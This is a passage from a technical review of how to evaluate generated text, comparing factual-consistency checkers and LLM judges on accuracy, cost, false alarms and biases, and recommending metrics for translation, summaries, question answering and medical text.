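| AlignScore | 75.6 | not given |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | $7.30 |
| MiniCheck, 7-billion-parameter version | 80.7 | not given |
| o3 | 82.1 | $8.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | $11.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| FaithLens, 8 billion parameters | 86.4 | $0.10 |

Si and colleagues' FaithLens leads GPT-5.2 by too little to matter, but it is much cheaper. At these rates, 100,000 checks would cost about $8 with FaithLens and about $1,275 with GPT-5.2. FaithLens also explains each verdict, which helps a person find the error.

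Other recent results for judges are similar. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, GPT-5.4 agreed with human labels of factual consistency 90.8% of the time, at 1.6 cents per question. The human annotators' own majority agreement rate was 91.8%, so there is little room to measure an improvement. Mistakes in the labels may account for some of the remaining disagreements. Si and colleagues used a cleaned version of their datasets because an earlier check had found 6.6% of the examples mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) addresses the same problem by having people review the benchmark's labels and the model's side by side.

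#### Does splitting a text into claims help?

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, found that it does. They produced a paraphrase and four increasingly false versions of each of 100 reference answers. In one example, the date of the Declaration of Independence changes from July 4, 1776 to August 5, then to 1781, and the final version says the Declaration freed the colonies from Spanish rule. A good score should fall at every step, giving a Kendall correlation of −1 with the level of error.

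When six open models gave an overall judgment, their correlations ranged from −0.70 to −0.86. RAGAS, a toolkit that compares the claims in an answer with those in the reference, reached −0.95 with GPT-4o-mini. A cheaper version, in which an open model splits the answer into pieces and an NLI model checks them, did about as well. The fairest comparison is Llama 3.3, which reached −0.86 as a judge and −0.94 when it only split the answer.

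Si and colleagues saw almost no benefit from splitting, which raised GPT-4.1's score from 83.0 to 83.3 and lowered GPT-5.2's from 86.1 to 85.9. This is compatible with Gharsallah and colleagues' result, because they measured how much of a long answer was wrong, while Si and colleagues asked for a yes or no on short claims. The fraction of supported claims falls as errors accumulate in a long answer. Splitting therefore seems worthwhile for long answers and unnecessary for single sentences.

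The test by Gharsallah and colleagues also uses minimal changes. Every false version is an edit of the same paraphrase, so the test doesn't show how the methods would do on near-copies.

#### False alarms and biases

A high detection rate is worth little if the judge also rejects correct text. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested how well three models find faulty steps in chains of reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 detected the most, 94.7%, but it also flagged 29.6% of the correct steps. The model with the best balance, o4-mini, detected 92.0% of the faulty steps and flagged 10.4% of the correct ones.

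Reasoning steps differ from factual claims, but the same arithmetic applies to both. Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false, and a judge has o4-mini's rates. The judge catches 46 of the false claims but also flags about 99 true ones, so only about a third of the claims it flags are false. That share falls as the system gets more accurate. A person should therefore check the flagged claims before anyone reports an error rate.

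LLM judges can also rely on facts learned in training instead of the source document. Ramprasad and Wallace tested GPT-4o-mini with documents altered to contradict well-known facts. It scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the documents were accurate. Such cases are rare, but they are likely to be concentrated in new findings, recent events and fiction. Empty phrases and harmless rewording affected GPT-4o-mini's scores less than those of the specialized checkers.

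*HalluScan* lists two further biases, towards certain positions in the prompt and towards long answers. It counters them with explicit criteria for each rating and a random order of claims. Gharsallah and colleagues add that a judge's verdict can depend on the wording of the prompt, and that a judge may share blind spots with the system it grades if the two models are alike. Using a judge from a different developer reduces the risk of shared blind spots.

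Scores that agree on average can also differ widely on single texts. When Ha and colleagues compared their panel of three judges with human experts on medical conclusions, the average difference was at most 0.31 points on a scale of 0 to 5. For individual conclusions, 95% of the differences were expected to fall between −1.18 and 1.46 in the best case and between −1.42 and 2.04 in the worst. A panel like this can be used to compare two systems over many topics, but not to confirm that a single conclusion is correct.

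### Choosing a metric by task

The choice depends on what the score has to decide and on how a typical error would look:

| Task | BERTScore is adequate for | It needs a second check when | Leave it out when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Comparing versions of one system, with independent references | Names, numbers or negations matter | The references are corrected output from a competing system, or the choice is between two good translations of one passage |
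| Summaries | Measuring how much of the reference a summary covers | Anyone will rely on the summary's facts | The claim is about accuracy, or the summaries are better than the references |
| Question answering | Noticing a sudden change in long answers after an update | The score will influence which system to use | The answers are short facts |
| Medical text | Noticing a sudden change in style or content | Always | The question is whether the text is correct or safe |

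**Translation.** A trained metric such as COMET should be the main score where it covers the language, and BERTScore can serve as a second opinion on systems that developers may have tuned to COMET. For scoring whole systems, an LLM judge is the stronger addition. The two-way entailment test between each sentence and its reference can catch changes of meaning in English output, and it should get a weight of 0.2 if a single number is necessary. Entailment works much less well when the candidate is compared directly with the foreign-language source. In Chen and Eger's tests, such scores correlated with ratings of single translations at 0.22 at best.

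An evaluation of summaries should report BERTScore recall for coverage and run a source-based checker on every sentence. An LLM judge then needs to check only the flagged sentences, and a person reads those that both reject. Five hundred summaries with ten claims each require 5,000 checks, which would cost about 40 cents with FaithLens and $64 with GPT-5.2 at the prices above. Someone should also read a random sample of the sentences that passed. If a sample of 200 contains no errors, the error rate among all passed sentences is probably below 1.5%.

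**Question answering.** For short answers, a string match can first check whether the reference answer appears in the system's answer. This takes little compute and rarely accepts a wrong answer. A judge can then read the answers that fail the check, since a correct answer may use another name for the same thing. For long answers, an evaluator can split the text into claims and compare them with the reference answer. RAGAS reports precision, recall and F1, as BERTScore does, but it counts claims, so a wrong date makes one whole claim wrong instead of slightly lowering an average over tokens.

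Medical text needs to be compared with its source, to catch invented claims, and with a trusted reference, to catch faults in the source. In Ha and colleagues' experiment with negated abstracts, a model that faithfully summarized the false evidence would have passed any comparison with its source. The judges gave low grades because they compared the conclusions with the published ones. A clinician should read any individual text that could affect a patient's treatment.
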